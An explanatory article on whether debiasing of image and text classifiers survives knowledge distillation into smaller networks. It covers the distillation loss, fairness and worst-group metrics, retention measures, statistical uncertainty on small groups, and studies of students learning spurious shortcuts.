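# How debiasing methods behave under knowledge distillation

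## What debiasing and distillation do

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of a large one, the teacher, on a set of inputs. Debiasing methods even out a model's accuracy, or its decisions, across kinds of examples or groups of people. Teams often debias a large model, find it too big or too slow to deploy, and then distil it. Standard distillation doesn't take groups into account, so the student can nearly match the teacher's overall accuracy and still lose much of the benefit of debiasing.

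Suppose the team wants an app that tells waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photographs, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of trees, so a network can classify most of them from the background alone. It then fails on a duck standing on grass. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test of this failure, the Waterbirds dataset. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. With ERM, ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead trains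 on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Combined with early stopping, which ends training before the network fits every example, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0% and lowered average accuracy to 93.2%.

In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same design. The ResNet-50 had been trained with group DRO and reached 90.8% accuracy on its worst group. With a loss that gave equal weight to the true labels and the teacher's predictions, the student reached 67.9%. Ordinary training took the same small network to only 33.8%, so the distilled student kept a good part of the correction. But a ResNet-18 trained with group DRO and no teacher did better, at 81.1%, as did a student distilled without the true labels in the loss, at 84.9%. Training without the teacher is not always possible,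 because group DRO requires annotations of the background in every training image, and whoever compresses the model may not have them.

### Distillation step by step

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, set out the procedure that most later work follows. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p, and distillation adds one parameter to it, the temperature τ:

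pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Train the teacher and freeze it.
2. Choose a transfer set, the inputs on which the student will imitate the teacher. The teacher's own training set is the usual choice.
3. Run the teacher on each input and compute its probabilities at temperature τ. These are the soft labels.
4. Run the student on the same input and compute its probabilities twice, once at τ and once at temperature 1.
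5. Adjust the student's weights to lower the loss below, and repeat.
6. Use the finished student at temperature 1.

The loss has two terms:

L = (1 − α) · CE(true label, student) + α · KL(teacher at τ ‖ student at τ)

CE is the cross-entropy, here the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives the correct class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of the teacher's probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the soft labels, which differs from the divergence by an amount that does not depend on the student, so training is the same with either.

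The parameter α sets how much the student learns from the teacher and how much from the labels. At α = 0 the student trains only on the labels, as in ordinary training. At α = 1 it never uses a true label, so the transfer set can be unlabelled. When α is between 0 and 1 and τ = 1, minimising the loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets, as *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows. For example, if the teacher gives a waterbird's true class a probability of 0.80 and α is 0.5, the student trains towards 0.90. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher.

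The temperature controls how clearly the student's targets reflect differences in the teacher's confidence. For example, a teacher might assign logits of 8 for waterbird and 0 for landbird to an easy photograph of a waterbird, and 4 and 0 to a harder one. At τ = 1, its probabilities for waterbird are 0.9997 and 0.98, so the student receives nearly the same target for both. At τ = 4, the value Lee and Lee used, they are 0.88 and 0.73, so the targets differ noticeably. As τ grows very large, minimising the second term approaches matching the logits after centring them for each input.

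Raising τ shrinks the gradients from the soft labels by a factor of about τ², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label term by τ² to keep its balance with the true labels. The loss above leaves out this factor, which is 16 at τ = 4. The same α therefore weights the two terms quite differently depending on whether the factor is included, which makes published settings hard to compare.

The usual explanation of why soft labels help is that they show which wrong answers the teacher assigns more probability. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network may be very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Most tests of debiasing have only two classes, so there is only one wrong answer, and the soft label gives a single number per example, the teacher's confidence. Anything the student learns about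 the teacher's debiasing from the teacher's outputs has to come from that number.

Even so, soft labels can transfer a lot of what a large network has learned. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 test errors and a small one that made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its last layer had learned too low an offset for that class. After they raised the offset by hand, it classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, though it had never trained on one. So a student can acquire behaviour on inputs that its transfer set lacks, although the class proportions in that set still affect its decisions.

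Some methods train the student to match the teacher's internal features, either in addition to its outputs or instead of them. These features are the numbers that the layers before the last one compute from the input.

### Where debiasing methods act

Sorting debiasing methods by the part of the model they change is useful because distillation transfers only the teacher's outputs, and perhaps its features, to the student.

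The simplest debiasing methods drop examples from the large groups, repeat examples from the small ones, or multiply each example's loss by a weight. Some variants need no group annotations and instead give extra weight to the examples that an ordinarily trained model gets wrong.

Other methods, such as group DRO and product of experts, change the training objective. Product of experts, which is common in language tasks, trains the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, so that the main model gains little from examples the biased one already classifies correctly.

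A third family of methods changes the model's internal features. Adversarial removal trains the model so that a second network cannot predict the protected attribute, such as gender, from the model's features. Related methods are designed to separate the spurious part of a representation from the rest.

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), keeps the features fixed and refits only the final linear layer on group-balanced data. Corrections at the final decision change only the rule that turns the network's probabilities into a yes or a no, for instance by using different cut-offs for men and women. Ordinary distillation does not copy these cut-offs, because they are not part of the soft labels or the features.

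The evidence covers these families unevenly. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) distilled teachers trained with each of eight debiasing methods, as well as teachers trained ordinarily. The debiasing methods included example reweighting, several product-of-experts methods, one method that works on features, and last-layer retraining. They did not include group DRO, adversarial removal, or any method applied at the decision stage.

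### Groups and fairness measures

In this literature, a group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the protected or spurious attribute, such as blond men or waterbirds on land. The invented counts below describe a classifier that predicts whether the person in a portrait is blond, tested on 500 women and 500 men.

| Group | Images | Predicted blond | Predicted not blond |
|---|---|---|---|
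| Blond women | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Blond men | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Non-blond women | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Non-blond men | 480 | 24 | 456 |

Average accuracy is (180 + 10 + 270 + 456) / 1,000, or 91.6%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group. The four groups' accuracies are 90%, 50%, 90% and 95%, so worst-group accuracy is 50%, for blond men. That group has 20 images, so each image accounts for five percentage points.

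Two further measures, defined as in *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024), compare women with men. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions across values of the attribute. The classifier predicts blond for 210 of 500 women (42%) and 34 of 500 men (6.8%), so the DPD is 0.352. The equalised odds difference (EOD), which takes the true labels into account, is the larger of the gaps in the true positive rate (the share of blond people whom the classifier labels blond) and the false positive rate (the share of non-blond people whom it labels blond). The true positive rates are 90% for women and 50% for men, and the false positive rates are 10% and 5%, so the EOD is 0.40. The ideal value of both measures is zero.

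A classifier can score well on one of these metrics and badly on another. A perfect classifier would call 40% of these women and 4% of these men blond, which gives a DPD of 0.36, slightly worse than the flawed classifier's. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou advise caution with DPD because it can mislead whenever the label's true frequency differs between the attribute's values. A classifier that never predicts blond has a DPD and an EOD of zero, an average accuracy of 78% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

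Real models show milder versions of the same split. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, altered common words in Amazon reviews to create a spurious attribute, then trained a language model to predict whether readers found the reviews helpful. Balancing the data across both label and attribute cut the equalised odds gap from 0.54 to 0.06. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Anyone judging a small model by one of these measures should at least check every group's accuracy too.

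### Spurious features and social groups

Robustness researchers want a model to keep working when a spurious feature no longer goes with the label, while fairness researchers want it to treat social groups alike. These are sometimes the same problem. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the usual task is to predict blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. When sensitive attributes like this define the groups, worst-group accuracy can serve as a fairness measure, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes. However, Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, consider the link between hair colour and gender unlikely to do significant representational harm.

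Either problem can occur without the other. A bird classifier that relies on the background harms no social group. A model can also do harm by using a correlation that is real and stable. Bell and Wang give the example of toxic comment detection. Minority groups receive a disproportionate share of online abuse, so a mention of such a group helps to predict toxicity, even in new data. A model that uses this correlation will flag harmless comments containing the word "gay" or "lesbian". The correlation is spurious if the term is defined by harm, but not if it means "fails to generalise". In Bell and Wang's survey of 287 machine learning papers on the subject, 126 appealed to generalisation and 80 to harm, with some papers in both counts.

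Most of the evidence on distilling debiased teachers concerns spurious features. Lee and Lee report worst-group accuracy, and Cheng and colleagues report accuracy on the worst group or on specially built hard examples. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou measure DPD and EOD in distilled students, but they trained their teachers without debiasing, so their results show how distillation affects fairness in general and only indirectly whether a correction survives it. Readers who need a small model with equalised odds across social groups will often have to extrapolate from tasks such as classifying birds and hair colour.

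### The recurring datasets

The same few datasets come up throughout this work.

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water or forest, with 95% of each kind on the matching background. That leaves 56 waterbirds on land and, by the count in LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, 184 landbirds on water.
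- CelebA has 162,770 training images of faces. The label is blond or not, the spurious attribute is gender, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- CivilComments consists of online comments with the labels toxic and non-toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic identity such as gender or ethnicity.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" go with contradiction in the training data, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs in the version by Sagawa and colleagues combine such a word with entailment.
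- HANS is a separate test set for models trained on MultiNLI. It targets another shortcut, the tendency to predict entailment whenever the two sentences share their words. "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "The judge thanked the lawyer", though the overlap is almost complete.

Results on the same dataset are not always comparable across papers. Lee and Lee score MultiNLI models on the negation groups, while Cheng and colleagues score them on HANS, so two "MultiNLI" results can concern different spurious features. On Waterbirds, average accuracy also depends on how it is calculated. The test set, unlike the training set, divides each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average accuracy to match the training proportions. For a model that relies on the background, an unweighted average over the same images is much lower.

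It is also unclear how much these datasets can establish. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared 22 training methods across eight benchmarks and found that the rankings often disagree. In earlier published results, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Waterbirds and CelebA passed their validity checks. MultiNLI failed because its results agreed no more closely with those of benchmarks where the spurious correlation adds similar difficulty than with those of other benchmarks. That verdict is less secure than the others because the difficulty score depends on the network, and nearly all the other benchmarks use images. Bell and colleagues say that scores from image and language networks are not comparable. They also hold that nobody should use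 CelebA for benchmarking, since its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Distillation studies still rely on CelebA and Waterbirds, but a debiasing method that transfers well on those two may do poorly on a developer's own data.

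## How to tell whether the debiasing survived

A distilled student's worst-group accuracy does not show on its own whether the debiasing survived, because even an ordinarily trained model classifies some of its worst group correctly. A full check needs four models, all tested on the same examples:

- the debiased teacher
- the distilled student
- the directly debiased student, which has the student's size and trains with the debiasing method but no teacher
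- the ordinary small model, which has the same size and trains with no debiasing and no teacher.

### Two questions and a measure of retention

Comparing the distilled student with the teacher shows whether the student kept what the teacher had. Comparing it with the directly debiased student shows whether distilling beat debiasing the small model directly. Cheng and colleagues make the same two comparisons in their benchmark. The ordinary small model supplies the zero point for measuring what the student kept:

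retention = (distilled student − ordinary small model) / (teacher − ordinary small model)

All three quantities are worst-group accuracies. At 0% retention, the student does no better on its worst group than it would with ordinary training, and at 100% it matches the teacher. In Lee and Lee's experiment, the student that trained partly on true labels kept (67.9 − 33.8) / (90.8 − 33.8), or 60%, of the teacher's gain. The student that never used true labels kept 90%. The small network they debiased directly would score 83% on the same scale.

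The two comparisons can give opposite answers, as these invented worst-group accuracies show.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Debiased teacher | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary small model | 40% | 40% |
| Distilled student | 80% | 60% |
| Directly debiased student | 85% | 50% |
| Retention | 80% | 40% |
| Distilled minus directly debiased | −5 points | +10 points |

Team A's student kept most of the teacher's gain, but debiasing the small network directly would have produced a better model. Team B's student lost more than half of the gain, but distillation was still the better choice because the debiasing method worked poorly on such a small network. The last row matters most to someone who just needs a good small model, provided they have the group annotations that direct debiasing may require.

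Retention becomes unstable when the teacher barely beats the ordinary small model. If the teacher leads by 4 points, a 2-point error in the student's score changes retention by 50 percentage points. Retention also doesn't separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of the teacher's size. If an ordinarily trained network of the teacher's size reached 60% in the example above, 20 points of the teacher's 50-point lead would come from size rather than debiasing. Distilling that ordinary large network as well would show how much of the student's gain comes from having a large teacher, debiased or not.

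Other papers define retention differently. Dey and Kumar (2026), in *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, define it as the student's score divided by the teacher's. By that definition, Lee and Lee's student, which scored 67.9%, has a retention of 75%, but their ordinary small model has a retention of 37% even though it had no teacher.

### How far the parity gap can grow

Simple arithmetic limits how much worse a student's demographic parity can be than its teacher's. Lina and Silva (2026) prove the result in *Model-to-Data Distillation for Graph Neural Networks* for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, but the relevant part applies to any classifier.

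Let T_A and T_B be the shares of groups A and B for which the teacher predicts the positive class, and S_A and S_B the student's shares. Adding and subtracting the teacher's rates gives

S_A − S_B = (S_A − T_A) + (T_A − T_B) + (T_B − S_B)

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes of its parts, so

|S_A − S_B| ≤ |T_A − T_B| + |S_A − T_A| + |S_B − T_B|

A group's positive rate can move only if some decisions in that group change. The last two terms are therefore no larger than d_A and d_B, the shares of each group on which teacher and student disagree:

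student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + d_A + d_B

For example, suppose the teacher approves 42% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 2 points. The student disagrees with the teacher on 3% of A and 8% of B. If every disagreement in A turns a rejection into an approval and every disagreement in B does the reverse, the student approves 45% of A and 32% of B. The gap is then 13 points, the largest the bound allows. If the changes within each group cancel out, the gap stays at 2 points.

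Measuring d_A and d_B requires knowing who belongs to which group, but it doesn't require labelled data. With labels, the same reasoning covers other measures. Accuracy on a group can't fall by more than the disagreement in that group, so a student that disagrees with its teacher on 3% of blond men loses at most 3 points of accuracy on them. Applying the bound only to people whose true label is positive limits how much the gap in true positive rates can grow, and the same holds for false positive rates among people whose true label is negative.

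Training software usually logs the KL divergence between teacher and student rather than their disagreement. Pinsker's inequality connects the divergence to predicted probabilities. If the teacher gives the positive class probability p and the student gives it q, then

|p − q| ≤ √(KL / 2)

with KL in natural logarithms. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality extends this to averages: within a group whose average KL is κ, the average difference in probability is at most √(κ/2). The bound then becomes

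student's gap ≤ teacher's gap + √(κ_A / 2) + √(κ_B / 2)

The gap in this version is between the groups' average predicted probabilities, not between their rates of positive decisions. A small KL does not guarantee similar decisions. If a student outputs 0.49 wherever its teacher outputs 0.51, the KL is only 0.0008, but the student reverses every decision made at a cut-off of 0.5. The KL should also be calculated from probabilities at temperature 1, because the finished student runs at that temperature.

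The average KL can also be low when the KL in a small group is high. Suppose group B makes up 5% of the data, and for each of its members the teacher outputs 0.65 and the student 0.35. The KL in B is 0.186. If the KL in group A is 0.001, the average over all the data is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.186, or about 0.010. By Pinsker's inequality, the student's predictions then differ from the teacher's by at most about 7 points on average across the whole dataset. But in B they differ by 30 points, and at a cut-off of one half the student reverses every decision about that group. Developers therefore need to compute the KL, like the disagreement, separately for each group.

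### Small test groups

Groups small enough in the training data to need debiasing are often small in the test set too. CelebA's test set has 19,962 images, and only 180 of them show blond men, according to the counts in both *ExMap* (2024) and *HSFM* (2026), two papers on group robustness.

Suppose a student classifies 144 of the 180 correctly, or 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for its true accuracy on such images. With n images, observed accuracy p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

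(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here that gives a range of 73.6% to 85.2%. If this were Team A's student, its measured retention of 80% could really be anything from about 67% to 90%, even if the teacher's and the ordinary model's scores were exact. Waterbirds gives more precise estimates because its smallest test groups have 642 images each, which narrows the margin to about 3 points either way at 80% accuracy.

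The more familiar interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), nearly matches the Wilson interval for 144 correct out of 180, but it is unreliable for smaller groups and for accuracies near 100%. For 19 correct out of 20, it runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with a known true accuracy. With 100 test items, the familiar 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the Wilson interval's coverage can drop to 89% in an extreme case, with 11 items and a true accuracy of 95%, and recommends the slightly wider Agresti–Coull interval. Either interval is adequate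 for most purposes.

Comparisons between two models are more precise when both models' predictions on each image are available. Suppose the directly debiased student gets 153 of the 180 blond men right and the distilled student gets 144, a difference of 5 points. From those totals alone, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 13 points, so the models could be equally good. But suppose the image-by-image predictions show that the models differ on only 13 images, with the directly debiased student right on 11 of them and the distilled student on 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Readers can't run this check when a paper publishes only group accuracies.

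Taking the lowest of several group scores also tends to understate worst-group accuracy, because chance lowers some scores. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups, and each group has 100 test images, the lowest score will average about 87%. The gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 6 points, though the true gap is zero. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows this distortion in common summaries of disparity. It also finds that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, can miss the true disparity far more often than it should, because the resampled summaries have the same distortion.

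Some groups are too small to judge. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) treats these groups as unresolved, not as fair, and recommends publishing each group's size, a confidence interval and the smallest difference the test could have detected. Its remedies include collecting more data and pooling groups. If someone suspects harm in a group that is too small, it suggests using other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses.

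### Repeated training runs

A confidence interval of this kind describes only one trained network. Retraining with a different random seed can produce a network with quite different fairness. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network 50 times to predict income from census data. Their fairness measure was average odds, the mean of the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates. It varied widely between runs, while the F1 score, a measure of overall performance, varied much less.

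To find the cause of the wide spread, Ganesh and colleagues changed one source of randomness at a time. Changing only the order of the training examples reproduced the spread, while changing only the network's initial weights made little difference. The fairness gap also jumped between consecutive epochs, or passes through the data, within a single run. They trace this to under-represented groups, on which the model's predictions are less certain and change more readily with the latest updates. A student's fairness therefore depends partly on which examples it saw last. They suggest using the spread across the later epochs of one run as a substitute for many runs, since this takes less compute. Their networks had no teacher, so we don't yet know whether soft labels would steady the results.

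The number of runs needed depends on the claim. To decide whether one finished student is fit to deploy, a developer needs to test only that student, with confidence intervals. A claim that a debiasing method survives distillation needs several seeds for both teacher and student. *HSFM* lists a standard deviation of 2.3 points over three seeds for group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so a 2-point difference between single runs there is very weak evidence. Choosing settings such as α and τ adds more noise. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, and when many settings are compared on so few images, the best one will tend to look better than it is.

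### Testing each bias separately

The random seed used in training can affect some biases much more than others, so individual biases can change a lot even when the overall score is stable. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model favours stereotyped sentences, to compare language models trained from different seeds. Their overall scores varied by 3.94 percentage points, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44.

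Debiasing can also make one bias worse while reducing another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes the "Whac-a-Mole" effect, documented in 2023, in which suppressing one spurious feature makes a model rely more on a different one. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (2023) applied debiasing methods to one protected attribute and found that fairness sometimes got worse for another that the method had ignored. For instance, a method that balances the data by sex can leave it less balanced by race. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) found that this side effect stayed within 5% for several methods but was much larger for Fair-SMOTE and Fair-Generate, which add synthetic examples. These papers studied debiasing without distillation, so their findings apply to the teacher. A developer who tests only the student for bias on a second attribute can't tell whether distillation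 caused a problem or the teacher already had it.

In a September 2026 audit, Dey and Kumar distilled TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data with 53 million parameters, into a network with 8,546 parameters. The smaller network predicts whether a person in the UCI Adult census dataset earns more than $50,000 a year. Accuracy barely changed, going from 84.95% to 84.50% on 2,000 test rows, but the fairness gaps for sex and race moved in opposite directions.

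| Measure | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference, sex | 0.180 | 0.176 |
| Equalised odds difference, sex | 0.093 | 0.080 |
| Demographic parity difference, race | 0.240 | 0.256 |
| Equalised odds difference, race | 0.431 | 0.490 |

An audit by sex alone would have shown a slight improvement. But the evidence that distillation widened the gap for race is weak. Dey and Kumar used a single seed, and they included any racial group with at least 20 test rows, so the smallest may contain only a handful of high earners. The true positive rate for Black people rose from 0.474 to 0.632. Those rates match 9 and 12 correct predictions out of 19, so the whole change may be due to three people. The Wilson intervals for those counts, 27% to 68% and 41% to 81%, overlap heavily. The audit also conflicts with the paper's main results, because it shows the true positive rate rising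 in all four racial groups, while the main results show it falling overall, from 0.612 to 0.595. These could both be true only if the few people left out of the four groups accounted for the entire fall.

The teacher in this audit was not debiased, so the results don't directly show whether a correction survives distillation. A direct test would debias the teacher for one attribute, measure bias on both attributes before and after distillation, and repeat the procedure over several seeds.

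### Reporting what distillation loses

Most distillation papers report how much of the teacher's main score the student keeps. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, April 2026) argues that they should also report what the student loses. Wang disputes the assumption that a student matching the teacher's headline score also matches its other capabilities. Training constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs it uses, so other behaviour can change. Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. The losses Wang lists include calibration, privacy, refusal of unsafe requests and reliability on particular classes or subgroups.

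Wang proposes measuring the loss of a capability by averaging the discrepancy between teacher and student over the inputs where that capability matters. For a debiased classifier, the natural choice of inputs is the small group. If the discrepancy is whether the two models' decisions differ, the average is that group's disagreement rate, which also appears in the parity bound.

Wang proposes that each paper include a short "Distillation Loss Statement". It would list the student's intended use, its main metric, the other capabilities that matter for that use and how the developers tried to preserve them. It would also list the difficult cases they tested, the losses they found or did not measure, the losses they accept and why, and the implications for anyone deploying the model. For Lee and Lee's student that used true labels, the losses would include a 23-point fall in worst-group accuracy.

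Wang considers the objection that listing losses is uninformative because compression always causes some. Wang agrees that losses are normal and asks only that developers name and justify the important ones. Wang also considers cost, and accepts that a narrow, low-risk application may need only a brief statement. The most important objection for debiasing is that a student can differ from its teacher for the better, as Dey and Kumar's did on sex. Wang responds by separating intended corrections from harmful losses, which requires judging what the student should do as well as comparing it with the teacher.

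The argument is logically sound, since a distilled model can match its teacher on one metric without matching it on another. But it doesn't establish how often distilled models lose something important. Wang's checklist of 50 papers illustrates the pattern but, as Wang says, is not a systematic review. Wang also sets no thresholds for acceptable loss, arguing that they depend on the use. A team distilling a debiased model can set its own before training, such as a minimum accuracy for every group and a maximum disagreement with the teacher within each group.

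## Why a debiased teacher can produce a biased student

A student learns from its teacher's outputs on the transfer set, but most debiasing methods change how the teacher is trained. Distillation does not carry over the group weights of group DRO, the second network of adversarial removal or the balanced data of last-layer retraining, because the distillation loss only compares the teacher's and student's outputs on each input and weights every input equally.

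In Waterbirds, for example, group DRO can make the 56 waterbirds on land account for a large part of the teacher's training loss. When a developer distils that teacher on the same images, those 56 make up only 1.2% of the examples. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the images, so a student can imitate a perfectly unbiased teacher quite well by classifying the background.

### A worked illustration

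The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any study. Let the core feature c be the kind of bird (+1 for waterbird, −1 for landbird) and the spurious feature s be the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). The two values of each feature are equally common, and c and s have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.9, they disagree on 5% of examples, as in Waterbirds.

The teacher is completely unbiased and outputs c. The student detects the background perfectly but the bird imperfectly. Its version of the core feature is c + n, where n is independent random noise with mean zero and variance v. Its output is a weighted sum:

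w_c (c + n) + w_s s

Least squares picks the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this output and the teacher's. Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

(1 + v) w_c + ρ w_s = 1

ρ w_c + w_s = ρ

and solving these gives

w_c = (1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

w_s = ρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

In the last column of the table, the noise is assumed to be normally distributed, and an answer counts as correct if it has the same sign as c.

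| Correlation ρ | Noise v | Core weight | Spurious weight | Accuracy where bird and background disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 95% |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 98% |

In the first row, an unbiased teacher yields a student that relies more on the background than on the bird. The student still classifies about 97% of its transfer set correctly, because it is almost always right when the two features agree. Its weights also give the closest match to the teacher on average. A student that used only the noisy core feature would have an average squared error of 0.20, and adding the background cuts this to 0.11. But the error averages 0.05 where the features agree and 1.21 where they disagree.

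Student capacity enters the calculation through v. A small network may not be able to compute the shape of a bill reliably, for instance, which would raise v. At ρ = 0.9, the background gets the larger weight once v passes 0.21. In *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation*, Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2023) say that distillation increases reliance on spurious features because the student has limited capacity. Blurry images or training that stops at a poor solution could also raise v.

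The transfer data enter the formula through ρ. The formula assumes unlimited data, so adding more examples in the same proportions would not help. Raising the share of mismatched birds from 5% to 25%, as in the third row, cuts the spurious weight from 0.51 to 0.13.

The spurious weight is zero if either ρ or v is zero. A student that computes the core feature perfectly (v = 0) can therefore learn from a badly skewed transfer set without becoming biased, as long as ρ is below 1. A weak student can also be unbiased, though less accurate, if the transfer set is balanced (ρ = 0). An experiment that varies only capacity or only the data could easily find no effect.

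Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, analyze linear classifiers without noise. With m input features, a student that matches the teacher's raw outputs on m + 1 suitable examples must have the same weights as the teacher. If bird and background were the only features, three examples would be enough, provided that the bird and background didn't match in at least one of them. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way, without a teacher, is only sure to learn usable core features when they are less noisy than the spurious ones.

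Real networks are nonlinear, and their errors in computing the core feature concentrate on hard images instead of occurring at random. The calculation therefore shows which direction the bias should move, but doesn't reliably predict by how much.

### Tests with planted shortcuts

Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested a case close to ρ = 1 with real networks. They distilled large image classifiers into small ones that only had to distinguish five kinds of wading bird, and pasted a handwritten digit into a corner of the images. Each digit always appeared with the same kind of bird in the transfer set, but the digits were random in the test set.

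The teachers were almost unaffected by the digits, with accuracies between 97% and 99.6%. Students that matched only the teacher's outputs scored 90–92% when the transfer set had no digits, 63–84% when half its images had them, and 24–46% when all did. These scores may overstate how well such students would do in practice, because Chormai and colleagues chose the training settings using validation images with random digits, which a developer who didn't know about the shortcut couldn't do.

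At ρ = 1 and any v above zero, the calculation puts all the weight on the spurious feature. A student that used only the digits would score 20% here, and the real students did somewhat better. One likely reason is that a teacher's confidence varies between images of the same bird, which the digit can't account for.

A student can also pick up a shortcut that its teacher never used. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) built images with up to three clues to the class: a photograph, a picture of a garment and the position of a box of scrambled pixels. Students trained to match the teacher's outputs mostly learned the simplest clue, the box. In some runs, the garment clue was missing from the teacher's training data but present in the transfer set, where it always went with the box. The student then learned to classify by the garment. Teacher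 and student were both ResNet-18s, so the student's size can't explain this.

Not every test finds more reliance on shortcuts after distillation. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) found no more in distilled classifiers of network traffic than in a directly trained student. The result applies to distillation at τ = 1 from a teacher with 96% accuracy, where the student received almost no information specific to its teacher.

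None of these studies used a debiased teacher. Chormai and colleagues' teachers did not use the digits because training had never rewarded using them, so they are a reasonable stand-in for a perfectly debiased teacher but not for a partly debiased one.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

The calculation assumes that training finds the best imitation available to the student. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that training often fails to do this. They trained students on teachers' outputs alone and measured how often student and teacher chose the same class on test images. With LeNet-5, a small early network, on handwritten digits, agreement passed 99% once the transfer set was large enough. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even though the student had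 the same architecture as the teacher and could in principle have matched it exactly. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, agreement reached 86% with the best of many data augmentation schemes.

Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Larger students barely helped, and extra data helped only a little. Students often failed to match their teachers even on the transfer set. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on 79% of those images after 300 epochs and on 83% after 5,000. But when the student's starting weights were a mixture of 37.5% the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student could therefore match the teacher almost completely, but normal training didn't find the weights that did so. In the calculation, this means v can be large even when the student is as big as the teacher.

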